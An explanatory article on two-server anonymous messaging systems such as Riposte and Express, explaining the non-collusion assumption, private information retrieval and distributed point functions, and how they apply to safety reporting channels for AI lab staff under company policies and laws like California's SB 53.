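# Two-server anonymous reporting channels for AI lab staff, and what happens when one organisation runs both servers

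## What a report gives away, and why designers split it between two servers

A two-server anonymous reporting channel is a messaging system that hides who wrote to whom. The sender's software turns each message into two random-looking pieces and sends one to each server. Anyone who holds both pieces can recover the message's text and address, but one piece alone reveals neither, so the sender's privacy depends on the two servers never pooling what they receive. *Riposte* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and Mazières, 2017) and *Express* (Eskandarian, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues) describe two of the main systems built on this idea, both with whistleblowers in mind. The same designs could carry a report from an AI company employee to the office that handles safety concerns, inside the company or at a regulator.

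### What encryption leaves visible

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that colleagues skipped a safety test before releasing a model. She sends a report over the company network to the safety office, which is the recipient (the person or office that reads the reports). Her software encrypts the text so that nobody between her and the safety office can read it.

Anyone who can watch the connection still learns the sender (her machine's network address, which company records tie to her name), the destination, the time, and the size of what she sent. These are metadata, meaning facts about a message other than its content. The destination alone is damaging, because people rarely contact a safety office unless they have something to report. Size can also help identify a message, because documents have fairly distinctive lengths. Eskandarian and colleagues note that a whistleblower's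 report to the inspector general of the US intelligence community was 25.3 kilobytes, and an anonymous opinion piece in the *New York Times* was about 9. If a 25.3-kilobyte message leaves one desk and a message of the same size reaches an inbox a moment later, an observer can match the two without decrypting anything. Express therefore pads every message, either to a single size or to one of a few standard sizes.

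Engineers call this kind of inference "traffic analysis". *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, the RFC Editor's 2013 guide for designers of internet standards, defines it as drawing conclusions from the presence, absence, amount, direction, timing, size or frequency of traffic, "even if flows are encrypted".

Logs can reveal who sent a report even if nobody was watching at the time. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues open with the example of a government employee who e-mails a reporter about waste or fraud, and whose name investigators could later recover from the mail server's logs. In the RFC Editor guide, an "eavesdropper" listens without authorisation, while an "observer" has at least tacit permission to be there, such as the relay that forwards a message or the recipient who opens it. An employer that logs its own network is an observer in this sense. The *Threat model* for GlobaLeaks,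 an open-source whistleblowing platform, classes a user who arrives through an ordinary browser as "confidential", because the platform protects the text but third parties might log the user's address.

### When few people could have known

Metadata does more harm when fewer people could have sent the report. The anonymity set is the group of people who, as far as an observer can tell, could each be the sender. In Riposte, if 50,000 honest users send something during the same period, each has an anonymity set of 50,000.

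That figure counts users of the system, and the contents of a report can shrink it drastically. Suppose the reader of a report can work out that only six people knew about the skipped test. If the reader also has a list of everyone who used the channel that week, the candidates are the people in both groups, and there may be only one. The size of an anonymity set therefore depends on what the observer knows. An internet provider that knows nothing about the test might have thousands of candidates, while the engineer's manager has six.

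A criminal case from 2017 shows how quickly a source can be identified. On June 1 a US intelligence agency told the FBI that a news outlet had obtained one of its classified reports. According to an FBI agent's affidavit, Garrick's *Criminal Complaint* (2017), the agency's internal audit showed that six people had printed the report. An audit of their desk computers then showed that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had been in e-mail contact with the outlet. On June 3 she admitted to the agent that she had printed the document and sent it to the outlet.

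She had sent the document by post, but the metadata from a separate e-mail contact was enough to narrow six candidates to one. Leaking a classified document to the press is very different from filing an internal safety report, but the candidates can be narrowed down in the same way. The group of six came from printing records, so no messaging system could have made it larger. A reporting channel can at most keep its own metadata from narrowing such a group further.

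### The trouble with Tor

Newsrooms already take anonymous submissions through SecureDrop, an open-source system that sources reach over the Tor network. Tor passes traffic along a chain of relays so that no single relay handles both the user's address and the destination's. It forwards data with little delay, so the timing and volume of what a source sends closely match those of what arrives at the SecureDrop server. An observer who watches both ends of the connection can compare the two patterns and link the source to the server, however strong the encryption is.

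Tor's designers knew this and set it aside. Perry (2023) recounts in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* that the original model excluded adversaries who could see the whole network or both ends of a connection. Tor picks entrances and exits at random to make it unlikely that one adversary will see both. An adversary who watches a fraction c/n of the network's entrance and exit capacity should therefore link only (c/n)² of the traffic. Someone who watches a tenth of the network would link about one connection in a hundred.

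That estimate applies to an outsider who can observe both ends of a connection only by chance. But an employer that runs the office network and hosts the reporting server can observe both ends of every report sent over that network, whichever relays are randomly chosen in between.

SecureDrop's *Threat Model* acknowledges that a local network can see that somebody is using Tor, and that an adversary able to observe all internet traffic may be able to link a source to a particular SecureDrop server or even a particular journalist. A similar attack happened in 2014, when attackers ran a number of Tor relays and altered the traffic passing through them. Freedom of the Press Foundation, the organisation behind SecureDrop, warned in *How the Tor traffic confirmation attack affects SecureDrop users* that anyone who had used Tor's hidden services, which SecureDrop depends on, between January 30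 and July 4 should assume that the attack had affected them. The attackers could have learned the location of sources who connected through their relays. They probably could not see what anyone submitted, and it was unclear how much they learned.

### Splitting the message

Two-server systems hide the link between sender and destination. In Express, the two servers jointly keep a table of mailboxes, which are slots that senders write to and owners read from. To write, the sender's software makes two secret shares, one for each server. These are random-looking pieces that reveal a value only when combined. The first can be pictured as random noise and the second as the message with the same noise mixed in, so combining them cancels the noise. The shares encode both the text and the choice of mailbox, so each server updates its half of the table without any sign of which mailbox has changed.

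Eskandarian and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker than Tor's original model did, one who controls the entire network, any number of users, and one of the two servers. They prove that this attacker still cannot tell which mailbox an honest sender wrote to, unless the attacker owns that mailbox.

An attacker in this model still learns that the engineer wrote something and when she wrote it. If only people with something to report used the system, that would be enough to incriminate her, so designers want many other people to send dummy messages that look the same, known as cover traffic. *Anonymous Messaging II*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, notes that Riposte has higher overhead than Tor, makes users wait until the end of a period before their messages appear, and relies on a few central servers that could become a target.

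### The condition

A server's operator is the organisation with administrative control over it. The recipient of a report may also be an operator. Eskandarian and colleagues imagine the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* running one server each, with individual journalists as recipients.

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy server. A "semi-honest" or "honest but curious" server follows the protocol but records whatever passes through it. A malicious server may do anything, including altering data, ignoring requests or publishing its secret keys. If one of the servers in Express is malicious, it can destroy messages or refuse to deliver them, but it cannot find out which mailboxes they were meant for.

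The protection depends on the two servers never combining their secret shares or logs, a condition called the non-collusion assumption. Privacy holds if at least one server keeps its share to itself, and the sender doesn't need to know which one. But if the servers compare records afterwards, the protection is lost completely, even if both followed every rule of the protocol.

The condition that servers must not collude varies with the number of servers. The fastest version of Riposte uses three and fails if any two collude, while a slower version tolerates collusion among all but one. Pung, which often appears alongside Riposte and Express, runs on a single untrusted server and doesn't need this condition.

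No two-server design based on secret shares can do away with the assumption that the servers don't collude. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on running a type of machine-learning model across two servers, calls the assumption inherent, because one server cannot reconstruct a value from its share but two servers together can. The shares have to add up to the message so that the recipient can read it, which means anyone else who holds both shares can read it too.

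### Four ways it can fail

The simplest failure is that the two operators agree to pool their records, which nothing in the protocol would reveal. *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, an RFC that the Internet Architecture Board approved in 2024, states that no technical protocol measure can currently guarantee that two parties are not colluding. Contracts, audits and minimal logging reduce the risk. The document also describes a less obvious route, in which the operators never deal with each other but both pass data to other parties, who might combine it. An outside firm that analyses logs for both operators could end up in that position without anyone planning it.

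There are reasons to think separate operators often won't collude. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for private document search, repeats Microsoft researchers' argument that collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal, or against the parties' business interests. *Silent Guardians* adds that incentive schemes can make collusion unprofitable. These are decent arguments, though the one about business interests requires two parties whose interests conflict.

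An attacker who breaks into both servers can combine the shares without either operator's consent. When the servers belong to unrelated organisations, the attacker has to break in twice, and *P²RAG* notes that attackers who separately compromise two systems may have no opportunity to coordinate. But servers with different owners can still share a flaw in their hardware or software, which lets a single exploit reach both. They are then in the same trust domain, a set of machines that one compromise, order or administrator can reach. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) recommends using different organisations, cloud providers and hardware, but describes absolute separation as very hard to achieve.

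Legal compulsion works even on operators who are honest and secure. A court or an authority can order each of them to hand over its records, and whoever receives both sets can combine them. Cryptography cannot prevent this if the operators have kept the records and comply. The SecureDrop guide to attacks and countermeasures lists legal threats among those that none of its technical or operational measures can mitigate. SecureDrop's threat model instead assumes that the host organisation wants to protect its sources and will resist every demand to identify them. That assumption is reasonable for a newspaper, but much less obviously so for an AI developer in the middle of a lawsuit or a leak investigation.

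The remaining way the split can fail is common ownership, which doesn't require collusion, theft or a court order. Dauterman and colleagues note that a single organisation is by definition a single party, and they consider a developer who backs up users' secret keys by placing one share with each of several cloud providers. Although different providers hold the shares, the developer administers all the machines, so anyone who steals the developer's credentials can recover every user's key. The developer could presumably recover the keys too, using its own credentials.

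An AI developer that sets up a reporting channel for its staff could easily end up running both servers, and so could a regulator. The software would be the same as in the published systems, and the proofs would still be valid, since each assumes that one server does not reveal its share. But it is unclear whether that assumption means anything when one organisation controls both servers.

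## Who runs the reporting channels open to AI lab staff

As of late 2026, an engineer who wants to report a skipped safety test can choose from several channels. Her employer probably offers one, the European Union's AI Office runs another, and California's attorney general runs a telephone hotline. Each either lets her withhold her name or promises to keep it confidential, but her protection depends mostly on promises about what the operator will record and who will read it.

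### Company hotlines

OpenAI publishes the most detailed terms. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, take them to the Compliance team, or use the "Integrity Line", which accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. Compliance manages the line and reviews each safety concern with subject-matter experts. It may then pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. It can also send questions to anonymous reporters through the line.

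OpenAI makes anonymous reporters an unusually firm promise: "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The promise is narrower than it first sounds, because it covers only what OpenAI can get from the Integrity Line. It doesn't address what the line's host could see, and it presumably doesn't cover OpenAI's own network, where visiting the line from a work computer could leave a record. One link in the policy points to a short address of the kind companies use internally, and a company server would normally have to redirect anyone who clicked on it. None of this is evidence that OpenAI keeps such records or would consult them.

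The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, reviewed the policy soon after its release. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called it the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published and counted 8 of its own 13 earlier recommendations as at least partly addressed. It also made two points about the people who read the reports. AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and the executives, and it noticed that only the appendix for EU countries requires OpenAI to get a reporter's consent before sharing identifying information.

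Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers only violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety commitments for increasingly capable models. Other misconduct falls under policies that were still unpublished in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline service. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions.

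The officer in charge of the safety commitments is well placed to judge whether a report is serious, but may also know which few people could have written it.

Much less is public about the other large developers. Before Anthropic published its policy, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, asked several developers multiple-choice questions about whistleblowing. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies, and said it allowed anonymous reports with specific technical measures to protect the reporter. xAI said it allowed anonymous reports but specified no such measures. It said staff could report to its lawyers, human resources, a manager or a public authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both picked the strongest option, which combines technical protection for anonymous reporters with confidentiality for people who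 give their names.

These answers include little detail about the systems. The questionnaire gave "anonymous hotline" and "encrypted system" as examples of technical measures, and a company could choose that option without naming its host or explaining what the host records. Meta isn't listed as a respondent. In January 2026 AIWI listed Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies that had not yet published their whistleblowing policies.

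Staff who report inside the company risk retaliation. AIWI cites a finding that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. But 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021 also began with an internal report, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reporters anyway. A good anonymous channel should still make retaliation harder, because an employer can retaliate only against someone it has identified or suspects.

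### What the law requires inside a company

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires "large frontier developers" to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can make anonymous disclosures (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may use the process if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules.

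The developer must then give the person who made the disclosure a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom that person has accused of wrongdoing.

The section contains no rule about encryption, logs or outside hosting, so a developer that ran the whole channel on its own machines could presumably comply. But because of the monthly update, the channel has to carry messages back to a person whose name the company doesn't know, as well as accept reports. A two-server version would have to protect that person both when sending a report and when collecting a reply.

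The definition of a covered employee also affects how well anonymity works. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or so narrowly that it includes only part of the safety team. If a developer opened its channel only to covered employees, the anonymity set could be no larger than that group. OpenAI's policy has no such restriction, which AIWI commends. Contractors generally fall outside the California law, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

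LawAI also found a mismatch that makes anonymity matter more. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported. If she reports an honest suspicion that doesn't meet the higher standard and her anonymity then fails, she has no claim under that part of the law, even though she used the channel properly. Even where the protection applies, the state's fine for a violation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company with revenue of $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

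Staff who report concerns may not know that they are owed updates. AIWI observed that OpenAI's policy refers to the California act but doesn't explicitly commit to monthly updates for those staff or quarterly reports for directors. OpenAI may do both in practice.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. California's SB 53 already contains these requirements, although the law firm presents them as going beyond California's law. The definition of a covered employee in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* is also nearly identical to California's.

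Illinois adds a second official hotline, run by its own attorney general, and changes its general whistleblower law. The synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes a ban, effective January 1, 2027, on retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations of the new act. Under that wording, Illinois employees seem to avoid at least part of the mismatch in California, since good faith would be enough both to report a violation and to be protected.

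### Channels run by regulators

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to those developers, such as employees, contractors and suppliers. They can submit reports and documents anonymously in any EU language. According to the Commission, they can also use a secure inbox to follow their case and answer questions without giving a name.

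According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members receive all the reports, and the office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2025) reports that the office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which had advised on drafting the channel's policies, thought the framework promising but said it couldn't verify the protections in practice.

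At first these confidentiality rules were the main safeguard. The EU's Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation against people who report certain breaches of EU law, but it wasn't due to cover breaches of the AI Act itself until August 2, 2026. That protection appears to have begun on schedule. FaceUp, a hotline vendor, states that the directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since that date, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that wider enforcement of the act began the same day. The EU had amended the act in July, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a delay to duties for high-risk AI systems.

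The Future of Life Institute warns that some member states may be slow to put the new protection into practice. It covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for lab staff from the AI evaluation group METR. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore use the AI Office's tool but would get no EU protection if her employer identified her. FaceUp points out that the directive doesn't require anyone to accept anonymous reports, so the AI Office does more than EU law requires by accepting them.

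California's official channel is a hotline run by the attorney general. It predates SB 53, which allows covered employees at AI developers to use it. *Labor Code section 1102.7*, as published by Public.Law, requires the attorney general to refer each call to the appropriate government authority. The officials handling the call must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. This rule doesn't make callers anonymous, because officials can know who called and still comply.

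More people in government may also read a report after it arrives. SB 53 permits the attorney general to send covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but exempts the reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly aggregate information about the reports, without anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

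### Independent routes

Some organisations help insiders before they approach an employer or a regulator. AIWI runs a Contact Hub that puts people in touch with specialist non-profits and with lawyers who work for free. A separate service, Third Opinion, is for insiders who aren't sure whether a concern is serious. AIWI says they can question independent experts anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information, and can help choose the experts. Another non-profit, Psst, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson was one of the specialists who contributed to AIWI's review of OpenAI's earlier policy.

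These organisations can help insiders decide whether to report and on what terms, without going to their employer first. But they can't order a developer to rerun a safety test. If the engineer wants someone to act on her report, it will probably have to reach the company or a public authority, and she'll then depend on the protections of the channel that receives it.

### What encryption protects

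In 2024 a dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts drew attention to how easily an AI company could silence its staff. Departing employees had to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already earned. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recounts how current and former employees responded with an open letter calling for a "right to warn about artificial intelligence". Among other things, the letter asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns. "Verifiably" implies that reporters should be able to confirm their anonymity without having to trust the operator, which most hotlines don't allow.

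EQS Group, a compliance-software company, very likely supplies OpenAI's reporting line. EQS sells a commercial hotline called Integrity Line and reports that more than 14,000 organisations use its products. OpenAI's line is on a domain named after that hotline, and EQS publishes its security page, *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline*, on the same domain. The AI Office's tool has an address with the same domain name but a different ending, which suggests that EQS supplies it too. That address appears in *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Neither OpenAI's policy nor the Commission's description of the tool names EQS.

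If one breach at a vendor could expose both channels, they are in the same trust domain. Shared hosting is not evidence that anyone combines the data, since thousands of unrelated organisations can rent the same software and keep their cases apart.

EQS's system encrypts the reporter's message with a public key, and EQS Group says that the customer holds the matching private keys. If the system works as described, EQS can't read the reports it stores. The company also sells AI tools that translate, classify and review reports, and those tools need readable text. EQS could offer them without gaining access to the reports only if the processing stays under the customer's control.

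Metadata has weaker protection. EQS Group says it logs no network addresses, takes no device fingerprints and collects no metadata tied to a reporter's identity. But a web server needs an address to send a page back to, so some machine has to handle that address even if nobody stores it. EQS also uses a firewall that blocks visitors whose traffic looks dangerous, so something inspects the traffic as it arrives. Outside auditors and penetration testers examine the service, which is a good reason to give the company's claims some weight. Even so, a reporter can't check for herself that logging is off on the day she writes, and encrypting her message wouldn't stop someone from turning it on.

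The promises therefore depend on quite different things:

| Promise | What it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The hotline vendor can't read a report | Encryption, with keys that the customer holds | Someone obtains the customer's keys |
| OpenAI can't get a reporter's metadata from its hotline | The host not recording it or passing it on | The host starts logging and shares the records |
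| The AI Office shares a reporter's identity only with consent | The office's own policy | Staff break the policy, or the office changes it |
| California officials keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review | State law | An official breaks the law, or the review ends |
| A large developer in California offers an anonymous internal process | State law, with "reasonable" as the technical standard | The developer builds a weak process |

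Only the promise in the first row depends mainly on cryptography. It protects the reporter from the vendor, but not from the company or regulator that receives the report, because the recipient needs the keys to read it.

A hosted hotline already divides some knowledge between two organisations. The vendor handles the reporter's connection but can't read her report, while the recipient can read it but can't see where it came from. If they pooled their information, they could link the report to a network address, so the reporter is relying on something like the non-collusion assumption. The division is weaker than the one in Express. A hotline vendor that logged its traffic would learn on its own that a particular address had contacted OpenAI's reporting line, whereas the logs of one Express server wouldn't reveal the destination.

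These policies, statutes and vendor documents contain no record of an AI lab or regulator deploying or proposing a two-server channel. Staff might not be free to build one themselves. OpenAI lists the "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" as an example of misconduct, though it also tells staff they are always free to report to an outside authority. A two-server channel inside the company would probably need its approval, and the company would control both servers unless it brought in another organisation to run one.

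## How a read or a write is split between two servers

Two-server privacy began with reading from databases. In *Private Information Retrieval* (1998), Chor, Goldreich and colleagues imagined an investor who wants to look up a stock price without the database's owner learning which stock it is. She could download the whole database, but it is usually far too large. They proposed keeping identical copies on two servers and sending each a query that looks random by itself. Fetching a record without the server learning which one is called private information retrieval (PIR). Riposte and Express reverse this technique to hide writes.

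### Reading one record out of eight

Suppose the database holds eight one-bit records: 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The reader wants record 3. Her software flips a coin for each record and lists the records whose coins land heads, say {1, 4, 6}. It asks server A for the XOR of those records, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Records 1, 4 and 6 are 1, 1 and 0, so A returns 0.

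The software then adds record 3 to the list if it is missing, or removes it if it is already there. Server B therefore gets {1, 3, 4, 6}, whose records are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and returns 1. Records 1, 4 and 6 went into both answers, so they cancel when the two answers are XORed, leaving 1, the value of record 3.

Server A's list came from coin flips that had nothing to do with record 3, so all 256 possible lists were equally likely. B's list did depend on record 3, but the list doesn't reveal that. If the reader had wanted record 5, B would have received the same {1, 3, 4, 6} whenever the coins gave A the list {1, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which happens one time in 256. Whichever record she wants, exactly one outcome of the coin flips sends B this list. Record 3's presence on the list isn't a clue either, since half of all possible lists contain it.

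Chor and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write Q_s(i, r) for the query that server s receives when the reader wants record i and her coin flips are r. The scheme is private if, for every server s, every pair of records i and j, and every possible query q,

Pr[Q_s(i, r) = q] = Pr[Q_s(j, r) = q].

The definition puts no limit on the server's computing power, so a server could work on the query forever and still learn nothing. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic privacy.

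### Shorter questions

Chor and colleagues point out that this scheme sends more data than downloading the whole database would. Naming an arbitrary set of records takes one bit per record, and the reader has to do this once for each server.

Arranging the records in a square reduces the amount of data sent and received. A million bits, for example, fit in 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The reader sends each server a random-looking list of columns, and the two lists differ only in the column she wants. For each row, each server XORs the bits in its listed columns and returns the result. The reader then XORs the two servers' answers for each row to recover the whole column, including the bit she wanted. She sends 2,000 bits and receives 2,000, instead of downloading a million.

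Arranging the database as a cube reduces the communication further. The reader makes two versions of a list for each of the three dimensions, and the two versions differ only at the coordinate she wants. Choosing one version of each list gives eight combinations, which could go to eight servers, but two are enough. Each server answers its own combination and the three that differ from it in a single list. The query doesn't reveal which coordinate changed in that list, so the server sends an answer for every possibility. The total is about 12 times the cube root of the database's size, or roughly 12,300 bits for a database of a billion bits.

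For almost twenty years, communication in the best two-server scheme grew with the cube root of the database's size. *2-Server PIR with sub-polynomial communication* (Dvir and Gopi, 2014) introduced a scheme whose communication grows more slowly than any fixed power of that size. It is still the best two-server scheme in the comparison in *Exponentially Fewer-Server PIR from Sparser S-Decoding Polynomials* (Gupte and Ragavan, 2026). That paper's own improvement, which GPT-5.5 Pro found in conversation with Gupte and Ragavan, helps only with four or more servers. Nobody knows how much further two-server communication could fall. The best proven lower bound is about 5 log n bits for a database of n bits, according to *Improved PIR Schemes using Matching Vectors and Derivatives* (Ghasemi, Kopparty and Sudan, 2024), which is far less than any known two-server scheme needs.

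Servers do no less work when the query is short. If a server skipped some records while answering, it would learn that the reader didn't want them. Henzinger and Ragavan (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval from Modular Forms*, cite a proof that servers storing only the plain database must read every bit of it for every query. Servers can avoid this by transforming the database in advance. Henzinger and Ragavan's two-server protocol does so with one extra bit of storage per server, and then reads only about n^0.82 bits per query.

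### Turning a read into a write

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues describe Riposte as private information retrieval run in reverse, an idea they credit to Ostrovsky and Shoup. The two servers now hold different tables of random-looking numbers instead of identical copies. Each table has one entry per mailbox, and a mailbox's contents are the sum of its two entries.

In a small example, there are four empty mailboxes, and the engineer wants to write 7 into mailbox 3. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers start again at 0 after 100, and 108 counts as 7. Her software sends four random numbers to server A. It then sends server B the four numbers that, added to the first four in order, give 0, 0, 7 and 0.

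| | Mailbox 1 | Mailbox 2 | Mailbox 3 | Mailbox 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to A | 23 | 88 | 41 | 5 |
| Sent to B | 78 | 13 | 67 | 96 |
| Sum | 101 | 101 | 108 | 101 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Each server adds the numbers it receives to its own table, entry by entry. Both tables started at zero, so A now holds (23, 88, 41, 5) and B holds (78, 13, 67, 96).

Suppose a colleague then writes 50 into mailbox 1, sending (60, 9, 77, 30) to A and (91, 92, 24, 71) to B. Each server adds what it receives to its table as before, so A's table becomes (83, 97, 17, 35) and B's becomes (68, 4, 91, 66). Every entry on both servers has changed, although only one mailbox has new contents. Adding the two tables gives (50, 0, 7, 0), which contains both messages.

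Server A received four random numbers from each sender. Server B's numbers were calculated to fit A's, but B can't work out the message from them alone. The 67 B received for mailbox 3 means a 7 was written there if A received 41, but nothing was written there if A received 34. B is equally likely to receive any set of four numbers, whatever the message and whichever mailbox it is for.

For both the read and the write, the software splits a row that is zero except at one position into two rows that each look random. Written as rows of bits, the lists {1, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 4, 6} are 10010100 and 10110100, and their XOR is 00100000.

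The problem is that the sender has to upload one number for every mailbox in the system. This is negligible with four mailboxes, but Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues calculate that with about a million mailboxes of one kilobyte each, each share would be a gigabyte. Uploads that large would make cover traffic impractical, since everyone who sent a dummy message would have to upload as much as the engineer.

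### Distributed point functions

Nearly all of that gigabyte is disguised zeros, which suggests that it could be compressed. A distributed point function (DPF), which Gilboa and Ishai defined in 2014, does this by splitting "write this value at this one position" into two compact secret shares.

A point function P_{ℓ,m} equals m at position ℓ and 0 everywhere else. A two-server DPF consists of two algorithms:

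- Gen(ℓ, m) produces two keys, k_A and k_B, which are the secret shares.
- Eval(k, x) takes one key and a position x, and returns that key's share of the value there.

For every position x, the two shares must add up to the right value:

Eval(k_A, x) + Eval(k_B, x) = P_{ℓ,m}(x).

The privacy condition applies to each key on its own. There must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that produces fake keys that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Its only inputs are which server's key to imitate and public facts such as the size of the table, so the fakes contain no information about the mailbox ℓ or the message m. Because a server can't distinguish its real key from such a fake, it can't extract anything useful about ℓ or m from the real key either.

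The vectors in the modulo-101 example already satisfy this definition. Gen(3, 7) produces the two vectors, and Eval returns the entry at position x. The keys are as long as the table, so they don't yet reduce the amount of data sent to the servers.

Riposte shortens them by laying the mailboxes out in a grid. For each row of the grid, a server's key contains a short random seed and one random bit. Both keys also contain the same extra row of data, v. The server stretches each seed to fill its row using a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can tell from random. If the row's bit is 1, the server also XORs v into the row.

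The two keys have the same seed and the same bit in every row except the one with the target mailbox. Both servers therefore fill all the other rows identically, and those rows cancel when the tables are combined. In the target row the seeds are different, s and s*, and the bits are opposite, so exactly one of the servers adds v. The sender has built v from the two stretched seeds, G(s) and G(s*), with the message mixed in at the right column. Combining the servers' versions of the row gives

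G(s) + G(s*) + v = the message in its column, and zeros elsewhere,

where + means XOR. Neither server can read the message out of v, because each is missing the other's seed for that row.

A key now grows with the sides of the grid instead of its area, so its size is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of mailboxes. An extra row adds a 16-byte seed and one bit to the key, whereas an extra column adds a kilobyte, so the best grid for a million one-kilobyte mailboxes has about 8,192 rows and 128 columns. The key is then 263 kilobytes, about 4,000 times smaller than before.

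*Function Secret Sharing* (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2020) gets much shorter keys by using a binary tree with a mailbox at the end of each path. Reaching one mailbox out of a million takes 20 choices between left and right. Each server starts at the top with its own random seed and a control bit, which is 0 for one server and 1 for the other. At every fork, the generator turns the current seed into a new seed and control bit for each of the two branches.

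The sender wants the servers to have different seeds and control bits along the path to the target mailbox, and matching ones everywhere else. Once both servers have the same seed and control bit at a fork, they do identical calculations from there down, so their results for every mailbox below cancel out. The difficulty is making the seeds and control bits match where a branch leaves the path.

For this, both keys include a correction word for each level of the tree, which a server applies only if its control bit is 1. On the path to the target, the two servers' control bits are opposite, so exactly one server applies the correction. The sender chooses the correction to cancel the difference between the two seeds on the branch that leaves the path. The server also applies it to the branch that continues towards the target, but the two seeds there were unrelated and stay unrelated. At the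 bottom of the tree, a final correction turns the remaining difference at the target into the message.

For a tree with n levels, seeds of λ bits and a message of b bits, the key is n(λ + 2) + λ + b bits long. For a million mailboxes and 128-bit seeds, that is 2,728 bits plus the length of the message. Doubling the number of mailboxes adds one level to the tree and 130 bits to the key.

| Encoding of the write | How a share grows with the number of mailboxes, N | One share, for about a million mailboxes of 1 KB |
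|---|---|---|
| One number per mailbox | N | 1 GB |
| Riposte's grid | √N | 263 KB |
| Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai's tree | log N | 1.4 KB |

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues knew that shorter keys were possible, but found the grid good enough for the table sizes they used. In 2022, *Programmable Distributed Point Functions*, by Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, still described the tree as the best two-party construction.

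The same keys work for reading. The reader splits a point function with the value 1 at the record she wants, and each server XORs together the records that its key selects. For a database of 2^25 (about 33 million) records, she sends each server around 2,500 bits.

The server still has to expand a short key into a full-length vector and add that vector across every entry in its table. If it skipped some mailboxes, its operator would know that the message hadn't gone to any of them.

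The compression also weakens the guarantee slightly. A DPF key hides the mailbox only from a server that can't break the pseudorandom generator, whereas the numbers in the modulo-101 example hide it even from a server with unlimited computing power. The generator is usually built from AES, a standard cipher, so this is not much of a worry. Two-server DPFs can't avoid this weakness. Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2022) note in *Information-Theoretic Distributed Point Functions* that DPFs need a computational assumption of this kind unless most of the servers are honest, and one honest server out of two isn't a majority. They built a three-server version that doesn't need the assumption.

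### When servers pool their queries

Everything so far assumes that A and B never compare what they received. Chor and colleagues defended this assumption on commercial grounds, arguing that the servers would be businesses selling private access, and that being caught colluding would be like a bank being caught in fraud. But they also said that a user with more to lose than the server "should not use a PIR scheme in which privacy depends on a noncollusion assumption".

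They considered this rare. It may be for investors looking up stock prices, but an engineer reporting her own employer could easily be in that position. The bank comparison also works only if somebody finds out.

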